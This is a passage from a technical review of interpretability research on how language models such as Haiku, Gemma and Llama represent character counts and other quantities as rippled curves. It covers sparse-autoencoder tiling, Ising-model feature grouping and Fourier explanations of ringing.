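Gurnee and colleagues found several more families of features that divide up a number's range in this way. The line width features respond to the number of characters between consecutive newlines, and their receptive fields overlap much as the count features' fields do. The line width feature that was most important for an attention head in the aluminum example fires when the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long.

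The dictionary has layer 0 features for token length that correspond roughly to short, medium and long words. They overlap, so some tokens activate both the medium and the long feature. None of them fires on certain common tokens, and the researchers suspect that a feature specific to each of these tokens encodes its length instead. If so, anyone who read token lengths from the short, medium and long features alone would miss some of the most frequent words in the text.

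Another family of features responds to how early the previous line ended, which helps the model predict the next word rather than the next line break. In the Gettysburg example, the first line stops six characters short of the limit. A word of five letters or fewer would have fitted with its space, so the next line has to begin with a word of at least six letters, and "fathers" has seven. These features are active around line breaks, and the researchers again warn that someone browsing examples might dismiss them as newline features.

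The last families of features respond to tables in Markdown, a plain-text format that separates table columns with vertical bars. On 20 synthetic tables, some features were active on the bars of a particular row and others on the bars of a particular column. Knowing the column helps a model predict whether the next cell should contain a word or a number. In larger tables, probes for the row and column number also form curves.

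There is less evidence for these families than for the character count. For tables and early line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues report patterns of activity but no interventions, so it is unclear how much Haiku relies on these features. The patterns do show that the arrangement is not limited to position in a line.

### Two descriptions and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. Each feature marks a stretch of the curve, and the strengths of the active features serve as local coordinates on it. In the other direction, following the weighted sum of the decoders as the count rises draws the curve. They also use the subspace and the probes, which makes four ways to read the count from an activation:

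| Description | What gives the estimate | What the researchers used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Ten features | Which features are active, and how strongly | Finding their way into the mechanism |
| Six-dimensional subspace | The activation's projection onto the subspace | Interventions |
| Curve | The point of the curve nearest to that projection | Explaining how the model builds and compares counts |
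| 150 logistic probes | The probability of each count | Analyzing the QK and OV maps of single heads |

The features match the curve well but not exactly, since they omit whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Averaging also removes some information from the curve, and some features in the dictionary do respond differently to the same count depending on the line width. Finding the curve requires knowing the relevant quantity in advance, but training a dictionary does not.

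The feature and curve descriptions differ most in length. A description that stops at the features is true but more complicated than it has to be, which Gurnee and colleagues call a *complexity tax*. For example, when an attention head compares position with line width, the feature description of its behavior is a table of weights, one for every pairing of a count feature with a width feature. If there were ten of each, the table would have a hundred entries for a single head, and it would not show that the entries follow a common rule. In the curve description, the head rotates one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset.

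The researchers spent a lot of time on that simpler account, which was possible because they could calculate the character count for every token. They had no comparable quantity for the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as working out that the next word is "aluminum", so they described those parts in terms of features. They consider any true and understandable account of a computation an achievement, even with the added complexity, and they call for methods that would find simpler structures automatically.

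*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* takes a step in that direction by grouping features according to how they fire together. Set $s_i$ to 1 when feature $i$ is active on a token and to −1 when it isn't. The researchers fit a model from statistical physics, the Ising model, to these values:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Features that tile a curve should have strong couplings of one sign or the other, because features for distant stretches of the curve never fire together. A method that looked only for features with similar activity would miss the pairs that exclude each other.

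On nine features, three each for colors, weekdays and temperatures, the couplings clearly separated the three groups. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, also separated them, but the similarity of the decoder directions did not. Applied to a whole dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered the temperature and color groups and also found one that the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific writing.

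The researchers call this grouping method a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct. They did not try it on line position. Even if it had grouped the ten count features together, someone would still have had to work out that the group represented the character count.

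## Does the tiling belong to the model or to the dictionary?

A dictionary is trained to use few features at a time, and this pressure alone could produce tiles on a bent curve. Haiku's count curve takes about six coordinates to describe. A dictionary with one feature per coordinate would need about six active features on nearly every token, while a dictionary of overlapping local features would need only two or three. So the dictionary might cut any smooth curve into stretches, whether or not the model treats those stretches separately.

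The hill-shaped tuning curves are easy to explain, since any thresholded unit that reads from a bent curve, including a neuron in the model's own MLPs, can respond to a single stretch of it. It is harder to explain the number and positions of the features, and to determine whether anything in Haiku depends on how they divide the curve.

### When extra features lower the loss

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask when dividing a curve among more features lowers a dictionary's loss. They study sparse autoencoders, the standard kind of sparse dictionary, and begin with points on a circle. Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reconstruct every point. Dictionaries with 8 or 24 features still reached a slightly lower loss, with each feature firing on a shorter arc, and the loss leveled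 off only after the dictionary had dozens of features.

The gain comes from the sparsity penalty. Suppose that $n$ decoder directions are equally spaced around the circle and that the two nearest ones reconstruct each point exactly. The total activity this takes, averaged over the circle, is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

where 1 is the lowest possible value. It comes to 1.27 for four features, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. This idealized calculation ignores the encoder's errors, but it shows why finer tiles pay and why they soon pay very little.

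A real dictionary has a fixed number of features, $N$, to divide among all the concepts in its training data. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of concept $i$, $n_i$ the number of features devoted to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ the loss that remains on it. Michaud and colleagues assume that concepts occupy separate, orthogonal subspaces and that each feature serves only one concept. Training then amounts to minimizing

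$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

If every concept is either present or absent, each needs only one feature, and a larger dictionary adds features for rarer concepts in order of frequency. With a curve, a tenth or hundredth feature for the same curve may still lower the loss a little. If the curve is common enough, that small gain can outweigh the large gain from covering a rare concept for the first time.

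The researchers then assume power laws for both quantities, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that concepts quickly become rare, and a small $\beta$ means that extra features keep helping for a long time. The number of concepts that get at least one feature grows as

$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta,\\[2pt] N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha. \end{cases}$$

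With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, doubling the dictionary adds only about 60% more concepts. A single curve that takes up many features can be enough to cause this shortfall. In one simulation, the most frequent concept was a manifold with a very small $\beta$, and every other concept was either present or absent. A dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

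Nearly every token has a character count, so the count is an obvious candidate for such a curve. But it has only one intrinsic dimension, and in the work by Ari Brill that Michaud and colleagues adapt, the loss falls faster on manifolds with fewer intrinsic dimensions. A curve should therefore stop gaining features sooner than a surface.

A second result also weakens the worry. When the researchers let the points vary in distance from the center, between 0.5 and 2, the loss leveled off at about $2d$ features for a manifold in $d$ dimensions, with two types of dictionary. This is probably because a feature with a threshold that fires on a short arc at distance 1 fires on a much longer arc at distance 2 and may not fire at all at distance 0.5. Features with no threshold work at every distance, and two per dimension are enough, one for each direction along the axis. Michaud and colleagues consider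 varying distance more realistic, since a concept can be present more or less intensely.

Haiku's ten features look more like the tiles on the circle than like two features per axis. Each feature's activation has a single peak, and only two or three features are active at once. With two features per axis, about half would be active at any count, and a feature would fire again each time the curve bent back towards its side. The closeness of ten to 12, the value of $2d$ for a six-dimensional space, is probably superficial. The count's intensity may vary too little to prevent tiling, or the curve's extra bends may matter. Michaud and colleagues say they do not know how such bends would affect the outcome.

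Michaud and colleagues also looked for fine tiling in existing dictionaries. Fine tiling should produce many pairs of features whose decoder vectors point in almost the same direction. Few features in the dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had such a close neighbor, though in some of these dictionaries between 10 and 100 features had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined further, every such neighbor was dead, meaning that it never fired in over 250 million tokens. Dictionaries for InceptionV1, an image classifier, had many more close pairs, which could be tiles or duplicates. Michaud and colleagues do not conclude whether real dictionaries have too few features for rare concepts.

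### Three dictionaries with similar receptive fields

Gurnee and colleagues compared count features from dictionaries of three sizes and found very similar receptive fields, including the gradual widening at higher counts, and a similar arrangement of decoder directions. They conclude that this way of dividing the curve is "in some sense canonical" and that runaway tiling does not seem to occur here.

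The comparison is good evidence against runaway tiling. If extra features kept lowering the loss on the count curve, a larger dictionary should have cut it more finely. But "canonical" implies more than the absence of runaway tiling. All three dictionaries learned from the same model with the same general method, so a bias in the method would appear in all of them. Varying the size does not test the effect of a different sparsity penalty, different random starting weights or another type of dictionary. The penalty matters most because it is what favors tiling.

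Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the start of the line fixes where the tiles go. The count curve has a fixed beginning, unlike a circle, where rotating a whole set of equally spaced tiles changes nothing and two training runs could therefore place them differently. If the first feature has to cover the first few characters, its width limits where the second can go, and the same holds for each later feature. This would explain the positions of the tiles but not their widths, so something else would have to determine why there are ten features rather than twenty. If the hypothesis is right, small differences should accumulate along the line, and tile positions should vary more between dictionaries far from the start. Gurnee and colleagues do not test the hypothesis.

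They do report one way the features split. Three features respond between about 20 and 45 characters into the line. The first is active whatever the line width, the second is more active in wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line. A count of 40 therefore activates different features in a document 45 characters wide than in one 120 characters wide.

The three features cover the same stretch of the curve and separate its counts by width, whereas the splitting that Michaud and colleagues describe would divide the stretch into thirds. The dictionary may have separate features for common combinations of count and width because that is an efficient encoding, even though the model represents the two independently. Alternatively, the model's activation at a given count may itself change with the width, in which case the three features would be tiles on a surface with two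 coordinates. Haiku represents the width itself only at newline tokens, so a word in the middle of a line could reflect it only through information that attention heads have brought forward, or through some other trait of wide documents.

Either way, the ten features are the ones that stood out when the researchers averaged over all widths. More features probably carry some information about position.

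### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* defines the alternatives to tiling precisely enough to measure them. Suppose that a manifold $M$ lies in a flat space of $k$ dimensions. A dictionary *captures* $M$ if one fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ features reconstructs every point of it to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\lVert\, x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \,\Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on } M .$$

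Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength the encoder gives it. Under capture, the same few features represent the whole manifold, and only their strengths vary with position. For the count curve, this would mean about six features that act as coordinate axes and are active all along the line.

A dictionary that devotes more than $k$ features to the manifold no longer has to use the same group everywhere, so features can specialize in different regions. The researchers call this tiling and distinguish two forms. In *shattering*, about one feature is active at each point, and the features divide the manifold with little overlap. In *dilution*, several partly redundant features are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of features can then be ten times $k$. The researchers regard dilution as the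 real problem for interpretability, because the features preserve the manifold's shape but don't have clearly separate roles.

They also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in the dictionary. The theorem requires that some $k$ features exactly span the flat space containing $M$, that the dictionary reconstructs $M$ with an error of at most $\delta$, and that

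$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1} .$$

An idealized encoder then captures $M$ with an error proportional to $\delta$. The inequality is called an *incoherence condition* because it keeps all the decoders nearly at right angles to each other. Under it, no other equally sparse combination of features can reproduce a point exactly, and any activity outside the right group must be small. The idealized encoder chooses features one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. Real encoders compute all the strengths in a single pass, which the theorem does not cover.

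For $k = 6$, the condition requires $\mu$ to be below 1/11, so every pair of decoders must be within about five degrees of a right angle. Haiku's ten count features cannot meet this condition if their decoders lie in the six-dimensional count subspace, because among any ten directions in six dimensions, at least one pair has an absolute cosine similarity of 0.27 or more. Gurnee and colleagues report that neighboring decoders are far from orthogonal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for capture, so capture is still possible but not guaranteed.

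The researchers tell the regimes apart by the signs of the couplings in their Ising model. Under capture, the whole group fires together, so the couplings are mostly positive. Under shattering, one feature being active implies that the others are inactive, so the couplings are mostly negative. Dilution gives a mixture of signs, because features for the same region fire together while features for distant regions exclude each other.

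A synthetic test shows all three regimes. The researchers built 48 shapes, six versions of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and embedded them in random directions of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained dictionaries of 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. For each shape, they kept only as many features as it has dimensions and measured how well those reconstructed it.

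The score was highest with about four active features. With fewer, individual features represented several unrelated shapes, and with more, redundant features fired together and diluted the representation. Even four active features cannot completely capture four of these shapes, which have about ten coordinates between them on average. Outside the best range, the couplings still showed which features belonged to which shape, most clearly with roughly 8 to 16 active features.

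To test a real model, the researchers trained five types of dictionary, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used 500 million tokens and gave each dictionary 8 or 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, then analyzed the dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as ages, temperatures, years and colors, they added features one by one, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the concept's number of dimensions. No compact group of features accounted for any typical concept, and the researchers conclude that current dictionaries are in the dilution regime.

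They did not test character counts; the closest concept they tested was sentence length, measured at the sentence's last token. Character counts also occur more often than most of their concepts. Temperatures and hex color codes are rare in ordinary text, whereas a dictionary is trained on some part of the count curve at almost every token, which may make it more likely to learn a tidy arrangement.

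In a comparison that bears directly on the "canonical" claim, the researchers matched features across the different types of dictionary and found that the decoder directions agreed only weakly. The features' activity on random text agreed slightly better. But when the researchers restricted the comparison to the points of one concept, the coordinates that the features jointly provided were highly consistent. If Haiku behaves the same way, a different type of dictionary would find a different set of tiles on the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues could not have seen this because they used three sizes of only one type of dictionary.

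### Where the ten features would fall

The same paper turns the regimes into a test with two numbers. One is the size of the group, $|G|$. The other is its *signed cohesion*, the average sign of the couplings over all pairs in the group:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \operatorname{sign}(J_{ab}) .$$

Capture requires a group of about $k$ features with $\rho$ close to 1. Both kinds of tiling require a group much larger than $k$, with $\rho$ close to −1 for shattering and nearer to zero for dilution. The researcher chooses a threshold $\tau$ that sets the boundaries.

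Gurnee and colleagues did not compute these couplings, so any classification of Haiku's features is an inference. Capture is unlikely, because only two or three of the ten features are active at a time. The group size fits neither shattering nor dilution well, because ten is more than six but not many times more. Ten features make 45 pairs. If the nine pairs of neighbors have positive couplings and all other pairs have negative ones, $\rho$ is −0.6. If the eight pairs two places apart are also positive, $\rho$ is about −0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the first case counts as shattering and the second as dilution.

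Even the sign of the coupling between neighboring features is uncertain, because it depends on the choice of text. In wrapped prose, some count feature is nearly always active, so when one of two neighbors is inactive, the other is more likely to be active, which lowers their coupling. In a sample with many long unbroken paragraphs, all ten features may often be inactive together, which raises it.

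Measuring the whole dictionary instead of the ten selected features would settle which regime applies. This would mean collecting every feature whose activity depends on the character count, including those that also depend on line width, and computing $|G|$ and $\rho$ on a broad sample of text. The measurement should also track how much of the count curve the features reconstruct as they are added one at a time. If the reconstruction stops improving at about ten features, the family is compact and close to shattering. If it keeps improving up to fifty or a hundred, the ten are the most conspicuous part of a diluted representation. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the ten features, but without an error figure for that reconstruction, it is unclear how much of the curve is left for other features to account for.

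### Neurons tuned to the same positions

None of these measurements can show that a tile exists in the model itself, because they all describe the dictionary. Neurons are better evidence. The seven count features in Gemma 3 4B that follow single neurons each match an MLP neuron that would respond to particular stretches of the line even if nobody had trained a dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these *neuron features*, meaning that a feature's encoder and decoder point in nearly the same directions as one neuron's input and output weights. The correlations between the features' tuning curves and those of their neurons range from 0.44 to 0.98.

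The eighth of the cleanest features at that layer has a blunter peak. Its tuning curve correlates at more than 0.7 with those of 462 neurons, but its weights match none of those neurons. It could reflect something the model spreads over many neurons or be a product of the training procedure.

Neuron features also tend to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. The researchers trained two sparse autoencoders on the layer 22 MLP output, changing only the random starting weights. Of the neuron features in one, 83% had a close match in the other, compared with 1.2% of the remaining features. If count features follow this pattern, those that match neurons are reproducible, while many of the others are just one of several arbitrary ways to divide up the count.

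Only 27 of Gemma's 142 peaked features match a neuron. Some of the tiling also comes from the dictionary. At layer 21, two features match the same neuron, and their peaks are offset from the neuron's. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that features that change from run to run may be tiling an underlying manifold, but leave this to future work.

These results are hard to carry over to Haiku. Gemma's neuron-aligned count features appear from layer 18 onwards, where the average activations first form a clear spiral, whereas Haiku's ten features are in its first few layers. Interventions on Gemma's count subspace also have more effect in layers 0 to 5, and removing the peaked neurons lowers the accuracy of newline predictions only slightly. In Haiku, attention heads contribute about four times as much as MLPs to the count representation. The Gemma results show that tiles can belong to the model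 itself, but Haiku's tiles may have a different origin.

### Dictionaries built for curves

If the tiles come from a penalty on individual features, a different penalty should make them disappear. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) test this with *block-sparse featurizers*, dictionaries whose basic unit is a block of several directions. The encoder gives each block a vector of coefficients, which can be positive or negative. In two of the three versions, only a fixed number of blocks stay active, those with the longest vectors. The third shrinks every vector and drops those that reach zero. Because sparsity is applied to whole blocks, an active block can use all its directions without making the representation less sparse. A single block can therefore follow a curve from end to end. The length of its vector shows how strongly the concept is present, and the vector's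 direction shows the position on the curve.

Fel and colleagues compared the method with others on synthetic sums of circles, spheres, tori and similar shapes. The score is the share of a shape's variance that its best-matching unit reconstructs, with a maximum possible value of 0.99. Two of the other methods, SMixAE and MFA, also date from 2026 and have multidimensional units. MFA describes each activation as a weighted average of several regions rather than as a sum, so it cannot represent two concepts that are both fully present.

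| Method | Share of variance recovered | After Fel and colleagues' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers (three versions) | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a fixed number of active features | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The synthetic data favor the block method because they follow its assumptions. Activations from DINOv3, a large image model, have no known answer to score against, so Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest bits, and fewer than an ordinary dictionary. Blocks that could use 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

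The closest parallel to the character count is InceptionV1's well-known family of neurons that detect curved lines in images. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and together they cover the full circle with some gaps. Ordinary dictionary features fill most of the gaps, and each of them also covers a narrow range. A single block stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole family as one connected loop. As the orientation makes one full turn, the block's largest component (59% of its variance) goes around once, the next (18%) twice and the third (12%) three times.

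Fel and colleagues conclude that the method, not the network, produces the many dictionary features. This is convincing for the number of features and their exact borders, since one block can replace them all. But it goes too far for tiling in general, because the curve detectors are neurons in InceptionV1 itself. The network therefore has its own coarse tiles, which the dictionary refines.

They worked only with image models, so it is unknown whether one block would hold Haiku's count curve. The block would need about six dimensions, twice the average in DINOv3. Smaller blocks would still split the curve, but by coordinates instead of by stretches. If one block did hold the curve, the activations would have a simpler description than ten features. To find out whether Haiku's later layers treat the stretches separately, researchers could move the count along the curve in small equal steps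 and watch the newline prediction. If the prediction jumped at the borders between receptive fields and barely changed within them, the model would be using something like the tiles. Gurnee and colleagues already moved the count this way on one prompt in their substitution experiment, but they did not compare the results with the features' borders.

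## Ringing: why distant counts resemble each other

The decoder directions of the ten count features share a pattern with the count curve. The vector for one character count has high cosine similarity with the vectors for nearby counts. The similarity falls as the counts move apart and drops below zero at moderate distances, where the vectors point in partly opposite directions. At larger distances it rises again, so the vectors for counts from quite different parts of the line are somewhat alike. Gurnee and colleagues call this *ringing*, the signal-processing term for an oscillation that follows a sharp peak.

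The ringing pattern appears in the average activations for the 150 counts, the weight vectors of the 150 logistic probes and the decoders of the ten features. When the researchers plotted each probe's response to tokens at each true count, they saw a diagonal band with two fainter bands on either side. The decoders show ringing in all three dictionary sizes. Probes for row and column numbers in large tables show it too.

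Some of the negative similarity may come from how researchers prepare the vectors. Average activations share a large component unrelated to the count, which researchers usually subtract before comparing them. The remaining vectors sum to zero, so each one's dot products with all the others must sum to a negative number. Something similar holds for the 150 probes, because adding the same vector to all of them doesn't change the classifier's predictions, and training leaves their sum close to where it started. Neither fact explains why the similarity rises again at greater distances, so this rise is more informative than the negative similarity.

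### Why a few dimensions leave echoes

Gurnee and colleagues explain ringing with a toy model of $n$ points spaced evenly around a circle, which is simpler than a line of text because it has no ends. Each point should resemble only its close neighbors, so the desired similarity $f(d)$ of two points $d$ steps apart is 1 at zero steps, positive for a few steps in either direction and zero beyond that. These similarities form a *circulant* matrix $X_{jk} = f(j-k)$, meaning that each row is a copy of the row above moved one place along.

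With $n$ dimensions and a suitable $f$, a set of vectors can match $X$ exactly. With fewer dimensions, the best approximation keeps only the eigenvectors of $X$ with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix rescales without turning it, and the eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. To see this, apply $X$ to a wave that completes $m$ cycles around the circle:

$$\sum_k f(j-k)\cos\frac{2\pi mk}{n} = \hat f(m)\,\cos\frac{2\pi mj}{n}, \qquad \hat f(m) = \sum_d f(d)\cos\frac{2\pi md}{n}.$$

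The sine terms cancel because $f$ is the same in both directions. The wave comes out unchanged except for the factor $\hat f(m)$, its Fourier coefficient. The sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same factor, so the waves come in pairs. If $\theta$ is the angle between two points, the desired similarity is a sum of these waves (for odd $n$):

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\hat f(0) + 2\sum_{m=1}^{(n-1)/2} \hat f(m)\cos m\theta\Big).$$

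Every wave has a crest at $\theta = 0$, so the waves add up there. Elsewhere, crests meet troughs and the waves cancel, so their sum can be a single narrow peak. If only the slowest few waves remain, they still add up at zero but no longer cancel completely elsewhere, and the ripples left over are the ringing.

Five dimensions have room for the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. For a very narrow peak the first few coefficients are almost equal, so suppose they are exactly equal. The point at angle $\theta$ then has the vector

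$$v(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\big),$$

and the similarity of two points an angle $\theta$ apart is

$$s(\theta) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos2\theta}{5}.$$

The table compares this with a second five-dimensional arrangement, in which the weights taper from 1 for the constant to 2/3 for the slow pair and 1/3 for the fast pair.

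| Angle between points | Similarity, equal weights | Similarity, tapered weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 36° | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 72° | 0 | 0.29 |
| 108° | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.04 |
| 180° | 0.20 | 0.11 |

With equal weights, the similarity reaches zero at 72°, falls to a minimum of −0.25 near 104° and rises to 0.2 at 180°. Points opposite each other are thus more alike than points a quarter of the circle apart. With tapered weights, the similarity never becomes negative and the rebound is half as high, but the peak is much wider, with a similarity of 0.29 at 72°. So having only five dimensions does not force strong ringing, which results from making the peak as narrow as five dimensions allow.

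Adding a few more dimensions doesn't remove the ringing, which disappears only when there are as many dimensions as points. With equal weights on $2m+1$ components, the first zero moves in to $360°/(2m+1)$, so the peak narrows, but the first dip stays deeper than −0.21 and more bands appear beyond it. This is related to the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of waves keeps overshooting next to a sharp jump no matter how many waves it includes.

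The extra waves also bend the curve. The vectors $v(\theta)$ go around once in one plane and twice in another, so a plot of three components shows a loop that rises and falls as it goes around. These rises and falls are the *ripples*. Subtracting the constant component leaves the shape of the curve unchanged but lowers the similarities. In the equal-weight example, the dip deepens to −0.56 and the value at 180° drops from 0.2 to zero.

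The same calculation describes interference between features. Suppose each feature's decoder is a point on the equal-weight circle, and each feature is read by projecting the activation onto its decoder. An active feature on the opposite side of the circle then adds 0.2 times its strength to the reading, and one 108° away subtracts about 0.25 times its strength. With unlimited dimensions, the decoders could be orthogonal and the readings would not mix. Gurnee and colleagues regard ringing in the curve and interference between the features as the same effect.

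Haiku's count features can each have a single peak even though their decoders ring, because their encoders cut off any input below a threshold. In the example, a threshold slightly above 0.2 would remove the false response from the far side of the circle and keep most of the true peak.

### Packing points on a sphere

The Fourier argument starts from a desired similarity and calculates the best vectors for it. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a simulation in which forces between points determine their arrangement. They placed 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions and let them move. Each point attracts the six nearest points on each side of it in the sequence and repels all the others. They chose this range to match the probes' error of about five characters. The sequence is a closed loop, again to avoid endpoints.

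The points settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities showed two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more and increased the ringing. As the number of points grows and the zone shrinks in proportion, the curve approaches one that fills the whole surface.

The exact force law matters little for the argument, but the published version is odd. For two points $d$ places apart in the sequence and at a distance $r$ in space, the force inside the zone is

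$$F = \frac{1 - (d-1)/2}{r},$$

where a positive value means attraction. The force is strongest for immediate neighbors, falls to zero at three places and becomes a repulsion at four. With a zone of six places, four of the six supposedly attractive places would therefore not attract at all. Either the formula contains a misprint or the effective zone is much narrower than the description implies. In both cases close points attract and distant ones repel, which seems to be enough to produce ripples.

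In three dimensions the result is a curve like the seam of a baseball, which winds around the ball while swinging up and down twice. A curve on an ordinary sphere easily gets stuck crossing itself, so the researchers recommend either widening the attractive zone until the points form a great circle and then narrowing it again, or starting in four dimensions.

Other researchers had already found such shapes in trained networks. In one of the earliest cases, Adam Yedidia reported in 2023 that GPT-2's learned vectors for token positions form a helix and that their cosine similarities ring. In the same year, Chris Olah and Joshua Batson's toy model of feature manifolds led Olah to predict ripples, which Liv Gorton later observed in the curve detectors of InceptionV1. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* shows baseball-seam curves for colors arranged by hue, dates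 of the year and years of the 20th century. The years also show widening.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley propose in that paper that distance within a concept corresponds to the length of the shortest path along its manifold, not to the straight-line distance between two vectors. This distinction matters because of ringing. In the five-dimensional example, the straight-line distance between two points shrinks again as they approach opposite sides of the circle, while the path along the curve keeps getting longer in exact proportion to the number of steps.

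In Haiku, the ringing grows from layer to layer. The researchers trained separate probes after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and plotted the similarities for counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120. With each layer, the central peak narrows and the secondary rings rise. The faster waves gain weight relative to the slower ones, which moves the similarity from something like the table's tapered column towards its equal-weight column. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the curve bending more as the model refines its estimate.

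The probes could also become sharper and ring more in later layers because the noise in the activations falls, even if the curve keeps its shape. A probe's direction depends on both the noise and the curve. To separate neighboring counts, a classifier has to emphasize the faster waves, which it can do only where they stand out from the noise. Repeating the comparison with average activations would help show whether the curve itself changes.

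### What "optimal" means in each argument

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal, but their arguments establish different kinds of optimality, and none is about how accurately Haiku breaks lines.

In the Fourier construction, the truncated vectors have the similarity matrix closest to $X$ that $k$ dimensions allow, as measured by the sum of squared differences over all pairs of points. This result is exact, but it depends on the researchers' choice of $X$ and on counting every pair equally. The sum penalizes a similarity of −0.25 between distant points as much as one of +0.25. In a model that detects matches, negative values might be harmless, since they cannot produce a false match, and an arrangement with a lower rebound might work better.

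A standard inequality gives another exact sense. For any $N$ unit vectors in $k$ dimensions,

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(v_i\cdot v_j)^2 \ \ge\ \frac{1}{k}.$$

Some overlap is therefore unavoidable, and the only choice is where to put it. The equal-weight circle reaches the minimum of 0.2 for five dimensions, while the tapered version has 0.23. Vectors scattered evenly over the whole sphere also reach the minimum without forming a curve. The inequality therefore explains why narrowing the peak moves overlap elsewhere, but it does not show that the rippled curve is the best arrangement.

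The simulated points are optimal only in that the forces on them balance. The researchers designed those forces to keep neighbors together and everything else apart, which is a plausible pair of aims. They also note that the simulation can get stuck in arrangements that are only locally stable. The simulation has nothing corresponding to the loss that training reduced in Haiku.

PCA captures the most variance possible with a given number of components, so Gurnee and colleagues use it as the standard for judging how well pure waves describe Haiku's curve. The waves capture at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance in the averages, so six waves capture at least about 85%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to widening. Waves of constant length suit a curve whose steps all look alike, but Haiku's curve separates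 low counts more finely than high ones.

The Fourier curve is a better model of Haiku's curve than the simulated curves are, because a single linear map moves every point on it one step along. An attention head needs such a map to compare position with line width, and the simulated curves generally don't allow one.

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" makes the broader claim that rippled manifolds optimally trade off capacity against the ability to distinguish values. The toy models make this a reasonable hypothesis. Testing it would require replacing Haiku's curve with other curves of the same size, retraining the layers that read it, and comparing the losses.

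### Limited capacity as the cause

If the ripples come from packing many counts into a few dimensions, something must limit how many dimensions the count can use. The toy models fix the number at five or six. Haiku's residual stream has far more, so the limit would have to come from competition with everything else the model represents. This is plausible, since the count cannot easily share its directions, but no one has measured the competition.

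The evidence within Haiku is consistent with the packing account but doesn't prove it. The sharper probes in later layers ring more, as expected if the number of dimensions stays about the same. But any narrow peak made from a few waves rings, so they would ring more whatever limited the number of dimensions.

A better test would be to train otherwise identical models of different widths on wrapped text. If capacity is the limit, a wider model should use more dimensions for the count and distinguish counts more finely. The ringing would not necessarily weaken, because adding dimensions in the simulation produced more bends and more rings. If the number of components stayed at about six at every width, the cause would more likely be the text or how the attention heads build the count.

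### Symmetry in the training text

A quite different account derives ripples from the statistics of language. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate frequencies. Earlier work had established that these models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

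$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

The co-occurrence of two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February appear together about as often as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this property *translation symmetry*, because moving both words by the same amount leaves their co-occurrence unchanged. The part of $M^\star$ for the twelve months is therefore approximately circulant, and by the derivation above its eigenvectors are waves. The slowest pair of waves arranges the months in a circle, and the faster pairs add the ripples.

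Their theory also covers quantities with two ends, such as historical years. In Wikipedia, the entries of $M^\star$ for months and for years fall off roughly exponentially with distance, as $e^{-\Delta x/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ sets how far the association reaches. The components of the embedding are then sine and cosine waves with amplitudes

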